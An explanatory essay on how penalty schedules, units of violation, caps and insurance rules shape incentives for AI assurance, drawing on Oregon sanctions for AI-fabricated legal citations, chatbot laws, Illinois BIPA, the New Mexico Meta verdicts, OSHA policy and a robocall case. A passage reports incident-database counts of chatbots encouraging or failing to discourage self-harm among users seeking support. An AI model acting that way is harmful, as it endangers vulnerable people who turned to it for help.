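# AI assurance when each failure is penalized separately

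## Instances, incidents and the cost of an AI failure

AI assurance is the work of showing, through evidence and checks, that an AI system meets a standard. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* traces the word "assurance" to accountancy and describes AI assurance as measuring, evaluating and communicating a system's trustworthiness. Firms that develop AI can assure their own systems, as the government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* notes, and outside assessors can do it for them.

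A system that handles millions of tasks will fail at some of them, and checking its output costs money. Someone has to decide how many failures are acceptable and how much of the output to check. Those decisions depend largely on the penalty schedule, the rule that turns the number of failures into a total penalty. Some courts and regulators penalize each failure, and others impose one penalty for the whole episode. Oregon's courts have recently done both in cases where someone filed legal authority that generative AI had invented.

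### The Oregon schedule for fabricated authority

In December 2025 the Oregon Court of Appeals fined a lawyer separately for each false item in a brief. Chief Judge Lagesen's opinion in *Ringo v. Colquhoun Design Studio, LLC* (2025) set the fine at $500 per false citation and $1,000 per false quotation or statement of law. The brief cited two cases that do not exist and attributed one invented statement of law to a real case, so the fine totaled $2,000.

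Lagesen called such filings grave because the lawyer breaks a professional duty, the court loses time, and false precedent endangers the rule of law. Of these harms, the lost time most clearly grows with the number of false items, since somebody has to search for each one. In each decision Lagesen cited for comparison, the court had imposed a single sum, such as $10,000 in California and $1,000 in Illinois, so the Oregon court seems to have come up with the per-item penalty itself.

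A federal court in Oregon adopted the formula nine days later. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a family dispute over a winery, the plaintiffs' briefs contained 15 invented citations and eight invented quotations. According to NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles*, an article on the Washington State Bar Association's website, the court fined the lead lawyer $15,500, which is the full amount under the formula.

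In March 2026 the Court of Appeals fined William Ghiorso, a lawyer in Salem, over a brief he had filed in November 2024 for a client whose marijuana production license the state had revoked. The Volokh Conspiracy's *$10K Fine for Lawyer Who Filed Brief Apparently Containing Many Hallucinations* (2026) reproduces long extracts from the opinion, by Judge Scott Shorr. The judges found at least 15 citations to nonexistent cases and at least nine quotations that appear nowhere in Oregon case law. At the *Ringo* rates, the fine would have been at least $16,500 ($7,500 for the citations and $9,000 for the quotations), but the court capped it at $10,000.

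Ghiorso said his staff had found little in the standard legal databases, turned to general search engines, and copied citations from a page that looked like legal analysis. Nobody checked the citations against the databases before filing. Opposing counsel pointed out the problem in April 2025. Ghiorso then did nothing about it for seven months, until the judges questioned him in person, as Law & Crime's *'Contrived from thin air'* also recounts.

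Shorr capped the penalty because Ghiorso's written response was due before *Ringo* came out, and because Ghiorso had explained in detail how the errors arose and had reported new office procedures. The ABA Journal, in *Opinion fining lawyer $10,000 for citing hallucinated cases*, links the lower figure to Ghiorso's poor health, but the opinion mentions his health only as part of his explanation.

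The *Ringo* penalty for *a* false citations and *b* false quotations or statements of law is 500*a* + 1,000*b* dollars, but Ghiorso's was capped at $10,000. If his 15 citations are counted first, the total passes $10,000 at the third of his nine quotations, so the other six added nothing to what he paid. The brief also misdescribed real cases, which carries a penalty of $1,000 for each false statement of law, but the judges did not count these. They wrote that, having decided on a cap, they had spent no further court resources on determining the number.

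A firm that knows its schedule in advance can plan around it, but Ghiorso could not, because he filed a year before the schedule existed. An Oregon lawyer would also pay the fine personally, because the state's compulsory malpractice cover excludes court sanctions. The OSB Professional Liability Fund, which provides that cover, explains in its newsletter *inBrief* (2026) that paying the sanctions would undermine their deterrent effect.

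The same court has also set penalties by the episode. In *Powell v. Employment Dept* (2026), decided in February, Joyce ordered a man to pay $500 for briefs containing several invented cases and quotations. Even two of each would have cost $3,000 under *Ringo*. Joyce imposed the same amount in *Boersma v. Davenport* (2026) for several invented citations, and in June the Oregon Supreme Court accepted an agreed $500 in *Witkin v. McGreevy* (2026). None of the three decisions ties the amount to the number of fabrications. All three concern people who filed without a lawyer, so the flat amount may reflect who was paying more than any view about how penalties should scale.

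Between *Powell* and *Boersma*, the Court of Appeals tried another basis for setting a penalty. In *Williams v. Honl* (2026), Lagesen ordered an appellant's attorneys to pay the other side's legal fees of $8,044.25, for about 23 hours of work. For six of the nine cases it cited, their brief included quotations that did not exist or propositions that the cases could not plausibly support. The problems were so pervasive that striking a few sentences would not have repaired the brief, and the opponent would have to answer a new one. This is close to an aggregate penalty, which is based on the overall error rate or the conduct as a whole rather than the sum of single failures.

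### From one failure to many

An instance is one occurrence of a failure, such as one false citation or one harmful reply from a chatbot. An incident is an episode that people treat as one event, however many instances it contains. Ghiorso's brief was one incident with at least 24 instances. Counting instances involves some choices. The court applied both of its penalty rates to an invented quotation from an invented case, and parties often dispute what the law should count as one breach.

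People who keep records of AI failures encountered the same distinction early. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) discusses the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of harms and near harms that involve AI. The paper defines an incident as an alleged harm or near-harm event in which an AI system is implicated. Some systems produce the same harm repeatedly. For example, if every misidentification by facial recognition at a checkpoint could get its own entry, editors would soon have more entries than they could process. The paper therefore groups repeats as "variants" of a known incident if they share its causes and systems and do similar harm. Most of these variants are instances in the sense used here.

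Grouping saves labor, but a count of entries gives little idea of how many failures there were. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched the same database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm among US users who had sought support. They found two entries for 2024, representing two instances, and 12 entries for 2025, representing between 10,014 and 110,025 instances. The 2025 range is rough, because an AI model made the assessment and some of the entries were composite accounts based on public statements, but even its lower end averages more than 800 instances per entry.

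Mengesha and colleagues also separate exposure, the number of opportunities for harm, from the frequency of harm per exposure. A firm needs to separate its volume, N, the number of tasks in a period, from its failure rate, p, the share of those tasks that fail before any check. The expected number of failures is N times p. If a firm's failure rate falls to a tenth of what it was while its volume grows a hundredfold, it should expect ten times as many failures.

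Checks remove some of these before they do harm. Coverage is the share of tasks that the firm checks. The catch rate, d, is the share of failures among the checked tasks that the check detects and stops. An escaped failure is one that reaches the world, either because nobody checked the task or because the check missed it. If the firm picks tasks to check at random, the expected number of escaped failures is

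x = N × p × (1 − coverage × d).

Suppose that 100 failures would occur without checks, that the firm checks half of its tasks, and that the check catches 90% of the failures it sees. Then the firm stops 45 failures and 55 escape. Ghiorso's office checked none of its tasks. The Oregon Court of Appeals' *Notice Regarding Court Imposition of Sanctions for Submission of Fabricated Authority* now requires anyone who drafts with generative AI to check that every cited case exists, every quotation appears in its source, and every paraphrase is a reasonable reading.

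### Two penalty schedules

Under a per-instance penalty, the firm pays a fixed amount, c, for each escaped failure, so its expected bill is c times x. Each further failure adds c, however many came before it. *Ringo* uses this kind of penalty, with a different c for each of two kinds of failure.

Under a per-incident penalty the firm pays a single amount, R, once at least one failure comes to light, and nothing more for the rest. Its expected bill is R multiplied by the chance of at least one escaped failure. To find that chance, start from its opposite. If each of N tasks has the same small probability x/N of producing an escaped failure, and the tasks fail independently of one another, the chance that none does is (1 − x/N) multiplied by itself N times. For large N this comes very close to e^−x, where e is the constant 2.718. So e^−x is simply the chance of no failure in a period when the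 firm expects x of them on average. With x = 1 it is about 37%. The expected bill is therefore

R(1 − e^−x).

Both formulas assume that every escaped failure is discovered. If only one in ten is discovered, at random, then x/10 replaces x in both.

When x is far below 1, the two schedules work almost the same way. In this range, 1 − e^−x is almost equal to x (at x = 0.1 it is 0.095), so the expected per-incident bill is close to R times x, which is the expected bill under a per-instance penalty with c equal to R. This is because a firm that expects so few failures will almost never have two in the same period, so a rule about the second one hardly ever applies.

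The two rules give different results when x is large. Under the rule that charges R once for any number of failures, one more failure adds R to the bill only if there would otherwise have been none, which has probability e^−x. The expected cost of the next failure is therefore R × e^−x, which shrinks quickly toward zero as x grows, while under the per-instance rule it stays at c.

### A running example

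In an illustrative example, a firm's AI system handles 10 million conversations a month and fails in 1 of every 100,000. Without checks, the firm can expect 100 escaped failures a month. The per-instance penalty c is $1,000, which matches Oregon's penalty for a false quotation. The per-incident penalty R is $10 million, which represents a large settlement or fine, and each month counts as one possible incident. The table gives the expected monthly bill for several values of x.

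| Expected escaped failures (x) | Per-instance bill | Per-incident bill | Cost of one more failure, per-incident rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | $10 | $99,502 | $9,900,498 |
| 0.1 | $100 | $951,626 | $9,048,374 |
| 1 | $1,000 | $6,321,206 | $3,678,794 |
| 5 | $5,000 | $9,932,621 | $67,379 |
| 10 | $10,000 | $9,999,546 | $454 |
| 100 | $100,000 | $10,000,000 | less than one cent |

The firm starts in the bottom row, with 100 expected failures a month. Halving them would save it $50,000 a month in penalties under the per-instance rule. Its initial bill is a hundred times larger under the per-incident rule, but the same reduction would save almost nothing because at least one failure a month would still be almost certain. For a firm in the top row, which expects one failure in a hundred months, one more failure would add almost $10 million to expected penalties under the per-incident rule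 and $1,000 under the per-instance rule. One more failure adds the same expected penalty under both rules when x is about 9.

The per-incident column assumes that failures are independent, but the per-instance column does not, because the expected costs of individual failures add up to the same total however the failures cluster. Suppose all the firm's failures come from a common fault, a single defect that produces many failures at once. A bad model update arrives on average in one month out of 100 and spoils 10,000 conversations, and the other 99 months have no failures. The average is still 100 failures a month, and the expected per-instance bill is still $100,000. The expected per-incident bill falls from $10 million to $100,000, because the firm now pays R in only one month out of 100. Ghiorso's errors look more like this second pattern, since by his account a good part of them came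 from one web page.

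## What counts as one failure

Both formulas use the number of failures as an input, but somebody has to decide what counts as one. In Ghiorso's case, the judges could have counted one brief, at least 15 citations, or at least 24 fabricated items. The unit of violation is whatever a law or contract counts as one breach, such as a message, a session, a person, a day or a whole system. Changing the unit can multiply the penalty by thousands even though the AI system's behavior is the same.

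### One chatbot fault, five units

Suppose an update to a companion chatbot introduces a fault, and the operator takes ten days to remove it. The fault affects 1,000 users. Each has five sessions in that time, one every two days, and gets 20 faulty messages per session. That makes 100,000 faulty messages in 5,000 sessions. The table shows the total penalty at $1,000 per violation. The last column shows what the total would be if the operator had removed the fault after two days.

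| Unit of violation | Violations in ten days | Penalty | Penalty if repaired after two days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message | 100,000 | $100,000,000 | $20,000,000 |
| Session | 5,000 | $5,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| User | 1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Day | 10 | $10,000 | $2,000 |
| System | 1 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Counting messages instead of systems makes the penalty 100,000 times larger. A legislature could offset this by setting a small penalty for each message, since one cent per message would also come to $1,000 here. In practice, the amounts vary much less than the counts. Laws on chatbots, biometric data or unfair trade practices in California, Oregon, Illinois, New Mexico and New York set maximum or fixed penalties between $1,000 and $15,000. A jury in one of those states counted almost 44 million violations.

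The unit also affects how much the operator saves by repairing a fault quickly. Removing the fault after two days instead of ten cuts the total penalty by 80% if the law counts messages, sessions or days, but saves nothing if it counts users, because all 1,000 have had a faulty session by then. A per-user rule gives the operator a good reason to try an update on a few people first, but no reason to hurry once the fault has reached everyone. A per-day rule gives the operator a reason to repair the fault quickly, but not to limit the initial release, since the penalty for a ten-day fault is the same whether it reaches 1,000 users or 10 million.

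### Companion chatbot laws

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers chatbots that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs. Section 22605 (California Legislature, *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)*) lets a person who suffers "injury in fact", meaning real harm beyond a breach of the rules, sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Oregon's SB 1546 sets the same $1,000 amount. According to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026), it became law in March 2026 and takes effect on January 1, 2027, so no court has yet had to count violations under it.

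Before the signing, lawyers at Baker Botts pointed out that Oregon's legislature had not defined "violation". They warned that if courts count each message as a violation, one person could claim tens of thousands of dollars, and a class action could be worth tens of millions. In the example, each user gets 100 faulty messages, so one claim would be worth $100,000 if counted by message and $5,000 if counted by session. California's damages clause uses the same phrase, "per violation", with no further detail.

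The bottom two rows of the table probably do not apply to these claims, because injured users bring them themselves. Each user with a valid claim has at least one violation, so if all 1,000 users were injured and sued, they would collect at least $1 million. Users without an injury collect nothing. If the fault injured only 30 people, the total would be at least $30,000, and as much as $3 million if each message counts as a violation. In California, the count also stops mattering when the harm is severe. A user who proves $2 million in actual losses gets $2 million whether the court finds one violation or 100.

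The duties give some guidance on how to count failures. An operator in California must publish details of its protocol on self-harm and must disclose on its platform that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. Omitting either looks like one failure, however many people use the product. Every three hours of continued use, the operator must also remind any user it knows to be a minor that the chatbot is not human. Each missed reminder could be a separate failure. In Oregon, operators must interrupt a conversation when a user expresses suicidal thoughts and refer the user to a crisis service. Since that duty concerns a conversation, a session seems a more natural unit than a message, but a plaintiff could still argue that every reply after the missed interruption was a new breach.

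Oregon's interruption duty will produce violations even at a careful firm. As Baker Botts noted, compliance requires software to classify what users mean in real time, which inherently involves some errors. A detector that catches 99% of 10,000 conversations that require interruption still misses 100. The penalty for those is at most $100,000 if each session counts as one violation, but if each message counts, it depends on how many more messages each person sent.

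New York instead sets its penalty by the day. Only the state's attorney general can enforce its companion law, and the maximum is $15,000 per day for a violation, as Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* explains. A ten-day fault counted as one violation would therefore cost up to $150,000. But the daily rate doesn't determine how many violations can run on the same day. New York's operators must tell users at the start of every session that they are dealing with an AI. If the fault in the example were a missing notice, and the attorney general counted each user's missing notice as a separate violation on each day, there would be 5,000 violations and the maximum would be $75 million.

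In *SB 1119* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analyzes a follow-up bill on children's safety by Senator Padilla, who also wrote SB 243. The state Senate passed the bill 39–0 before the committee's July 1 hearing.

### Fingerprint scans in Illinois

Oregon's wording could lead to a dispute that Illinois has already had. The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act lets people sue firms that collect their fingerprints or similar data without notice and consent, for $1,000 if the firm was negligent and $5,000 if it acted intentionally. In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), the Illinois Supreme Court held that a new claim arises with every scan or transmission. Under that rule, a worker who clocks in and out by fingerprint would gain hundreds of claims a year.

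The legislature responded in August 2024. Under its amendment, a firm that repeatedly collects the same biometric data from the same person by the same method has committed "a single violation", and the person can recover at most once. Several trial judges then held that the amendment did not apply to cases already pending. On April 1, 2026, the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in *Clay v. Union Pacific* that it did apply to them.

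Maatman, Ryan and Zmick, in *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively*, give the example of Reginald Clay, who alleged that Union Pacific required him to scan his fingerprints about 1,500 times to access its facilities. At $5,000 a scan, he could have claimed $7.5 million, but under the amendment he can claim at most $5,000. The amendment therefore cut the railroad's possible liability to him by a factor of 1,500 for the same conduct.

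The plaintiffs argued that *Cothron* had made every scan a violation, so the amendment erased thousands of violations and was too substantial a change to apply to the past. The judges answered that *Cothron* had only settled when a claim arises, and that the amendment limited what a court could award without changing the number of violations. That reading does not quite fit the amendment's phrase "a single violation", and Canter, a privacy lawyer, describes the result as one recovery for "a single collective violation". The total is the same on either reading. The distinction mattered because Illinois courts apply changes in remedies to pending cases, but generally not changes in rights and duties. The Illinois Supreme Court could still disagree, since it has the last word on Illinois law.

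The number of failures counted against a firm can therefore change between the time it acts and the time it pays. Employers who installed fingerprint clocks before 2023 did not know that each scan would become a claim, and those who reserved money for claims after *Cothron* may now have set aside far too much.

Whether a per-person count makes sense depends on how harm accumulates. Once a firm holds a worker's fingerprint, the 1,500th scan adds little to the invasion of privacy, so one recovery per person roughly matches the injury. A chatbot that encourages self-harm may do more damage with each session, but under a per-person rule the operator would pay nothing for the later ones. Even under the Illinois formula, a firm that scans a worker's finger at a time clock and the same worker's face at a door would probably owe two recoveries, because it has collected different data by different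 methods.

### Statements and audiences in New Mexico

In 2026, two New Mexico juries applied the state's Unfair Practices Act to Meta and counted violations in very different ways. The maximum penalty in both cases was $5,000 per willful violation.

The earlier trial, which ended on March 24, concerned the safety of teenagers on Meta's platforms. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) quotes the jury instruction for counting violations. Jurors had to decide how many people under 18 in the state had used a platform because nobody had properly informed them of the risks, or would not have used it if properly informed. The unit was therefore a teenager whose behavior the missing information had affected. The jurors counted 37,500 and applied that number to each of two claims, one for unfair or deceptive practices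 and one for unconscionable practices, for a total of 75,000 violations and $375 million in penalties.

The state had asked for more than $2 billion, in effect counting every teenage user as misled. *Meta faces $375m penalty as jury finds liability* (Dinzeo, Hughes and Swift, 2026) reports that the state multiplied 208,700 teenage users by $5,000 and then by two. The jurors did not explain their lower count in court, though KANW's *Santa Fe jury awards New Mexico $375M in Meta child exploitation case* (2026) notes that it equals a quarter of the state's teenagers. Quartz reports that one juror later told a local newspaper the count was the panel's estimate of how many teenagers Meta's conduct may have affected.

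If 37,500 is a quarter of New Mexico's teenagers, there are about 150,000 in total, far fewer than the 208,700 users in the state's calculation. This is probably because user statistics count accounts, and some people have several. Even counting by person therefore requires a method for working out how many people the records represent. Meta paid for each of the 37,500 teenagers under both claims, which doubled the count.

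In August, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay a further $567 million to reduce the public nuisance that he found its platforms had created. The New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026) puts the total at $942 million. The $567 million will fund prevention, screening and treatment, so its size does not depend on a count of violations. Meta disagreed with the ruling and said it would appeal, according to Fox Business' *New Mexico court orders Meta to pay $567M, overhaul teen protections*. Stonelake, a former Meta employee who has sued the company, adds in *Meta to Make Platform Changes and Pay Nearly $1 Billion* that the five years of changes Biedscheid ordered will stop during an appeal if Meta posts a bond.

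The other case grew out of the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy harvested data from millions of Facebook users. In September jurors found that 26 of 29 statements by Meta and its leaders about privacy, hate speech and other policies were misleading. Knauth and Novak Jones (2026), in *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed*, explain that the jury multiplied the statements by their potential audience in the state to get over 43 million violations. The exact figure for deceptive practices was 43,899,720, and The Dispute Index's *Meta disputes New Mexico's $25 billion Facebook penalty* (2026) notes that this counts violations, not residents.

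That is an average audience of about 1.7 million per statement. In 2020 Facebook had 1.4 million active users in New Mexico, and the state had 2.1 million people. The state's lawyers argued that Meta's statements had deceived every resident, including those who did not use Facebook. ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026) reports that jurors accepted this argument and found 2.1 million violations on some counts. The next table shows what the penalty would have been under other units, at the $5,000 maximum.

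| Unit of violation | Violations | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading statement | 26 | $130,000 |
| Active Facebook user in the state | 1.4 million | $7 billion |
| Resident of the state | 2.1 million | $10.5 billion |
| Statement multiplied by potential audience | 43.9 million | $219.5 billion |

Judge Francis Mathew accepted the jury's count and the $5,000 maximum but reduced the total to $25 billion. Hendricks (2026), in *'No corporation is too powerful'*, calculates that this is about $570 per violation. Meta had asked for no more than $3.45 billion, and the state had asked for $35 billion to $40 billion. For Meta, lowering the penalty per violation from $5,000 to $570 has the same effect as removing almost nine-tenths of the violations from the count.

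The count is probably the weakest part of the judgment. Peter Ormerod, a law professor at Villanova University, told Knauth and Novak Jones that Meta's best argument on appeal is that nobody proved any particular person had seen or relied on the statements. The March jury at least had to estimate how many teenagers would have acted differently. Eric Goldman of Santa Clara University objected to duplicate counting and asked, "How many times can a single person be duped by the same entity?" A resident who could have seen all 26 statements counts as 26 violations, or $130,000 at the full rate. But Daryl Lim of Penn State Dickinson Law noted that the statute provides a penalty for each willful violation, so a huge total does not by itself prove error. Meta also argues that the total exceeds the constitutional limits on fines.

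Torrez, the attorney general, expects an appeal to take three or four years. In the meantime, interest accrues at 15% a year, or roughly $10.3 million a day.

The same method could apply to what AI developers say about their products. If a firm makes a misleading claim that its chatbot is safe for children, a court that follows Mathew would count a separate failure for each person who might have read it. The penalty for that one claim could then exceed the total penalty for the chatbot's harmful replies.

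### A workplace test for grouping failures

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has had to decide what counts as one violation for decades, because one inspection can find the same hazard many times. It usually groups such hazards, but since 1990 its policy has been to cite each instance separately in some cases. At first this applied only to "egregious" willful violations. In January 2023 the agency extended it to certain serious violations, such as those involving falls, trenches and unguarded machines, and to poor recordkeeping. OSHA's *Instance-by-Instance Citation Policy for Serious, Repeat, and Other-Than-Serious Violations* (2024) then extended it to serious and repeat violations of any of the agency's standards.

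Under the 2024 policy, inspectors may separate the instances only if two conditions hold. The wording of the standard must allow it, for example by requiring something for each machine or each employee, and no single method can be enough to remove the hazard in all the instances. Where no specific standard applies and OSHA relies on an employer's general duty to keep a workplace safe, the hazardous conditions must also be separate. Inspectors must fully document each instance, including the employer's knowledge of it and the employees' exposure to it.

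Even then, separate citations are optional. OSHA reserves them for cases where it needs them for deterrence and where at least one aggravating factor is present:

- the violations relate to a death, a catastrophe or a permanently disabling injury or illness
- the employer has a history of willful or repeat violations, or of failing to correct them
- the inspection uncovers violations of those kinds, or a significant number of serious ones
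- the employer's recordkeeping is deficient across the board.

OSHA illustrates the single-method condition with falls. If ten workers near an unprotected edge each need their own harness, an inspector may cite ten violations. But if the employer had a guardrail on site that would have protected all ten, and its policy was to use guardrails, the inspector should cite one. OSHA (2026) lists maximum penalties of $16,550 for a serious violation and $165,514 for a willful or repeat one, so grouping ten serious violations lowers the maximum total penalty from $165,500 to $16,550.

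It is hard to tell how much the agency still uses the policy. In her May 2026 memorandum on penalties, Erin Gilmore, the acting director of enforcement, kept the previous year's maximums and described larger reductions for small employers, but did not mention instance-by-instance citations. Since the 2024 policy leaves the decision to regional officials, OSHA could stop using it without withdrawing it.

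It is also sensible to ask of an AI fault whether one fix would end all the failures. In the chatbot example, the operator could stop the faulty messages to all 1,000 users at once by restoring the previous version, so there is one violation under this test. If the update had introduced five unrelated faults that each needed its own repair, there would be five. The count no longer depends on how much users type or where the software divides sessions, so operators could not lower it by merging sessions, nor could plaintiffs raise it by splitting up replies. Engineers' records of software changes would often show whether a single repair ended the problem.

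A drawback of this test is that the number of violations doesn't depend on how many people the fault hurt. A firm deciding how much to spend on preventing a bad update ought to consider all the harm the update could do. If injuring 1,000 users counts as one violation with a fixed penalty, the firm pays the same as if it had injured one, and a large firm has no more reason to be careful than a small one.

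What counts as a "fix" is also unclear. Any operator can end any fault by switching the system off, and if that counts, every AI failure is a single violation. OSHA avoids this in its guardrail example by asking what the employer had on site and what its policy was. The equivalent for a chatbot might be an earlier version that the operator kept ready to restore. Oddly, though, under this narrower test a firm that had a remedy ready and did not use it would commit one violation, while a firm with no remedy could commit many.

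A workplace guardrail protects everyone behind it, but most repairs to a language model are partial. If retraining reduces harmful replies from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, it prevents nine-tenths of them, and it is unclear whether that counts as a single method of abatement. The number of failures can also depend on whether one considers prevention or repair. If Ghiorso's office had followed one rule, to check every citation against a legal database, it would have caught all the fabrications. Once they were in the brief, though, somebody had to deal with each one separately. OSHA mostly considers hazards that are still present when the inspector arrives, but many AI failures are over before anyone counts them.

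The test therefore seems to suit a bad update or a wrongly configured filter much better than the background errors of a working model. It would also need to give the operator a reason to fix the fault quickly. OSHA penalizes delay separately, charging an employer up to $16,550 for each day past the deadline for correcting a hazard, generally for no more than 30 days. At those rates, a chatbot operator that had until the end of day three to fix a fault and finished on day ten would pay up to $16,550 for the fault and up to $115,850 for the seven days of delay.

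Legislators could also state in the law what counts as one violation, so that less depends on a test. OSHA's rules on training and protective equipment expressly create a separate duty toward each employee, so an employer who trains nobody may commit as many violations as it has workers. A single class could presumably train all of them, yet OSHA lists training among the standards suitable for separate citations. This suggests that clear wording matters more than whether one fix would correct every violation. A similar sentence in Oregon's chatbot law would have settled whether to count messages, sessions or users.

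### Occurrences in insurance

Insurers have to count failures too, because most liability policies limit what the insurer pays for one "occurrence" and set a separate aggregate limit on its total payments during the policy period. The policyholder often pays a deductible for each occurrence. When one defect injures many people, someone has to decide whether the injuries count as one occurrence or many.

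American courts have used two main tests to count occurrences. Under the cause test, which most of them follow, injuries with the same underlying cause form one occurrence. Under the effect test, each injury is its own occurrence. A bad chatbot update that harms 1,000 users is therefore one occurrence under the cause test and 1,000 under the effect test.

The next table shows what an insurer would pay under an example policy for two faults that each cause losses of $5 million. The policy has a deductible of $10,000 per occurrence, a limit of $1 million per occurrence and an aggregate limit of $10 million.

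| Losses | Insurer pays under the cause test | Insurer pays under the effect test |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 users lose $5,000 each | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| 100 users lose $50,000 each | $1,000,000 | $4,000,000 |

Under the effect test, the firm recovers nothing for 1,000 small losses, because each falls below the deductible. For 100 larger losses, it recovers four times as much as under the cause test, because each loss has its own limit. A firm that faces a per-violation penalty always wants a low count, but it may want a high count when it claims on its insurance, so it could tell a regulator that a bad update was one event and tell its insurer that it was 100.

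The cause test resembles OSHA's single-fix question and has the same weakness, since the result depends on how far back one traces the cause. Five faulty updates in a year could count as five causes, or as one if they all resulted from a decision to release updates without testing them. The frontier AI laws that refer to harm from a "single incident" leave room for a similar argument.

Some insurers now avoid this question by not covering generative AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for much of the American market, introduced optional clauses for general liability policies that exclude injury and damage arising from generative AI. Where such a clause applies, the insurer pays nothing under either test. Even without one, a policy may not cover statutory damages, just as Oregon's malpractice fund does not cover court sanctions. Baker Botts advises companies with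 chatbots to check whether their technology and cyber policies cover statutory damages.

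## Flat fines, caps and error-rate thresholds

Even when the definition of a single failure is settled, the penalty does not have to rise with each one. Many penalty schedules stop growing, much as an insurer pays nothing beyond its policy limit however many injuries follow. Three common types are flat fines, caps and error-rate thresholds.

A flat fine is the per-incident penalty, R, under another name. After one failure has triggered it, the next costs nothing.

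Under a cap, the penalty grows by c for each failure until the total reaches a ceiling, after which further failures add nothing. A flat fine is the extreme case, in which the firm reaches the ceiling at its first failure.

Under an error-rate threshold, a firm pays nothing for failures until their rate passes a set level, and then it pays a fixed sum. One more failure therefore costs the firm the whole sum if it pushes the rate past that level, and nothing otherwise.

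A firm deciding how much to spend on prevention doesn't yet know how many failures it will have, so it has to multiply these costs by their probabilities. Suppose the firm in the running example, with its 10 million conversations a month, would owe at most $100,000 a month under each schedule. The flat fine is $100,000. Under the cap, the firm pays $1,000 for each of the first 100 failures and nothing for any after that. Under the threshold, it pays $100,000 if more than 100 conversations fail, a rate above 1 in 100,000. The table gives the expected cost of one more failure if failures are independent and all are discovered.

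| Expected escaped failures (x) | Flat fine | Cap | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $36,788 | $1,000 | less than one cent |
| 10 | $4.54 | $1,000 | less than one cent |
| 50 | less than one cent | $1,000 | less than one cent |
| 100 | less than one cent | $487 | $3,986 |
| 150 | less than one cent | less than one cent | $0.31 |

When the firm expects 10 failures, only the cap gives it much reason to prevent another one, and when it expects 150, none of the schedules does. The error-rate threshold has little effect unless the firm is close to it, where one more failure costs about $4,000, compared with $1,000 under a plain per-failure penalty.

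### Marginal deterrence

A penalty can discourage people from offending at all, and can discourage those who already offend from doing more. Economists call the second effect marginal deterrence. *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (Stigler 1974, first published in 1970) gives the example of a thief who loses a hand for stealing $5 and so might as well steal $5,000.

Stigler used the idea to explain why governments don't make every punishment severe. Catching offenders is expensive, while raising a fine costs little. A 10% chance of a $1,000 fine deters roughly as well as a certain $100 fine, so a government could save on police by raising fines. But if a minor assault carries the death penalty, no harsher penalty is left to deter murder. Stigler concluded that expected penalties should rise with the offender's expected gains, so that a larger offense is never more profitable than a smaller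 one.

An AI firm rarely chooses to let its system fail, but it chooses how much to spend on prevention and how quickly to repair faults. Suppose an operator discovers a bad update on a Friday evening, after becoming liable for a flat fine. Further failures over the weekend won't increase the fine, so the fine gives the operator no reason to call in its engineers before Monday.

The effect of a flat fine also depends on how often failures are discovered. Stigler pointed out that someone who offends repeatedly is more likely to get caught at least once. If each failure has a 1% chance of discovery, the chance that at least one is discovered is 1% for a single failure, 63% for 100 and more than 99% for 500. With a flat fine of $100,000, the 101st failure therefore adds $366 to the expected fine. If the chance of discovery rises to 10%, the 101st adds only 27 cents, because one of the first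 100 would almost certainly have triggered the fine already. Better detection therefore makes a flat fine less effective against firms that fail often, even though it makes the fine more effective against firms that fail rarely.

### A billion-dollar robocall verdict

Judges sometimes impose a cap after the fact, as the Oregon court did when it limited Ghiorso's fine to $10,000. The question of a cap also arose, over a far larger sum, in a robocall case against ViSalus, which sold weight-loss products through a network of promoters. The company ran a campaign to win back people who had left, and by 2015 its automated system could place tens of thousands of calls at the push of a button. Under the federal Telephone Consumer Protection Act, anyone who receives an unlawful recorded call can recover the greater of their actual loss or $500 per call. In 2019, in a class action brought by former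 promoter Lori Wakefield, an Oregon jury found 1,850,440 unlawful calls. At $500 each, these came to $925,220,000, of which Wakefield was entitled to $2,000.

ViSalus asked the trial judge, Michael Simon, to reduce the award to less than a dollar per call, but he refused (Insurance Journal, 2020). He wrote that under the company's theory, a penalty that was lawful for one violation would become unlawful if the defendant committed enough violations.

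The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, sent the award back to the trial court in 2022. Judge Tallman (2022), in *Wakefield v. ViSalus, Inc.*, held that a total can violate the constitutional right to due process even when the amount for each violation does not. He took the test from a 1919 Supreme Court case about railroad fares, which asks whether an award is "wholly disproportioned to the offense and obviously unreasonable". To apply it, a trial judge should consider seven factors:

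- the amount each plaintiff would receive
- the total award
- the nature and persistence of the violations
- how culpable the defendant was
- awards in similar cases
- whether the violations were substantive or technical
- the circumstances of the case.

The ViSalus case bears on the question of technical violations. After the Federal Communications Commission tightened its rules on written consent, it excused several companies that had relied on older consent forms. It gave ViSalus the same waiver nearly two months after the verdict, which was too late to help with liability because ViSalus had never raised consent as a defense.

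Tallman mainly argued that adding up many awards can turn compensation into punishment. A fixed sum such as $500 is usually meant to compensate for a loss that is hard to measure, deter the conduct and punish it. In a large enough class action, he wrote, punishment can outweigh compensation and deterrence.

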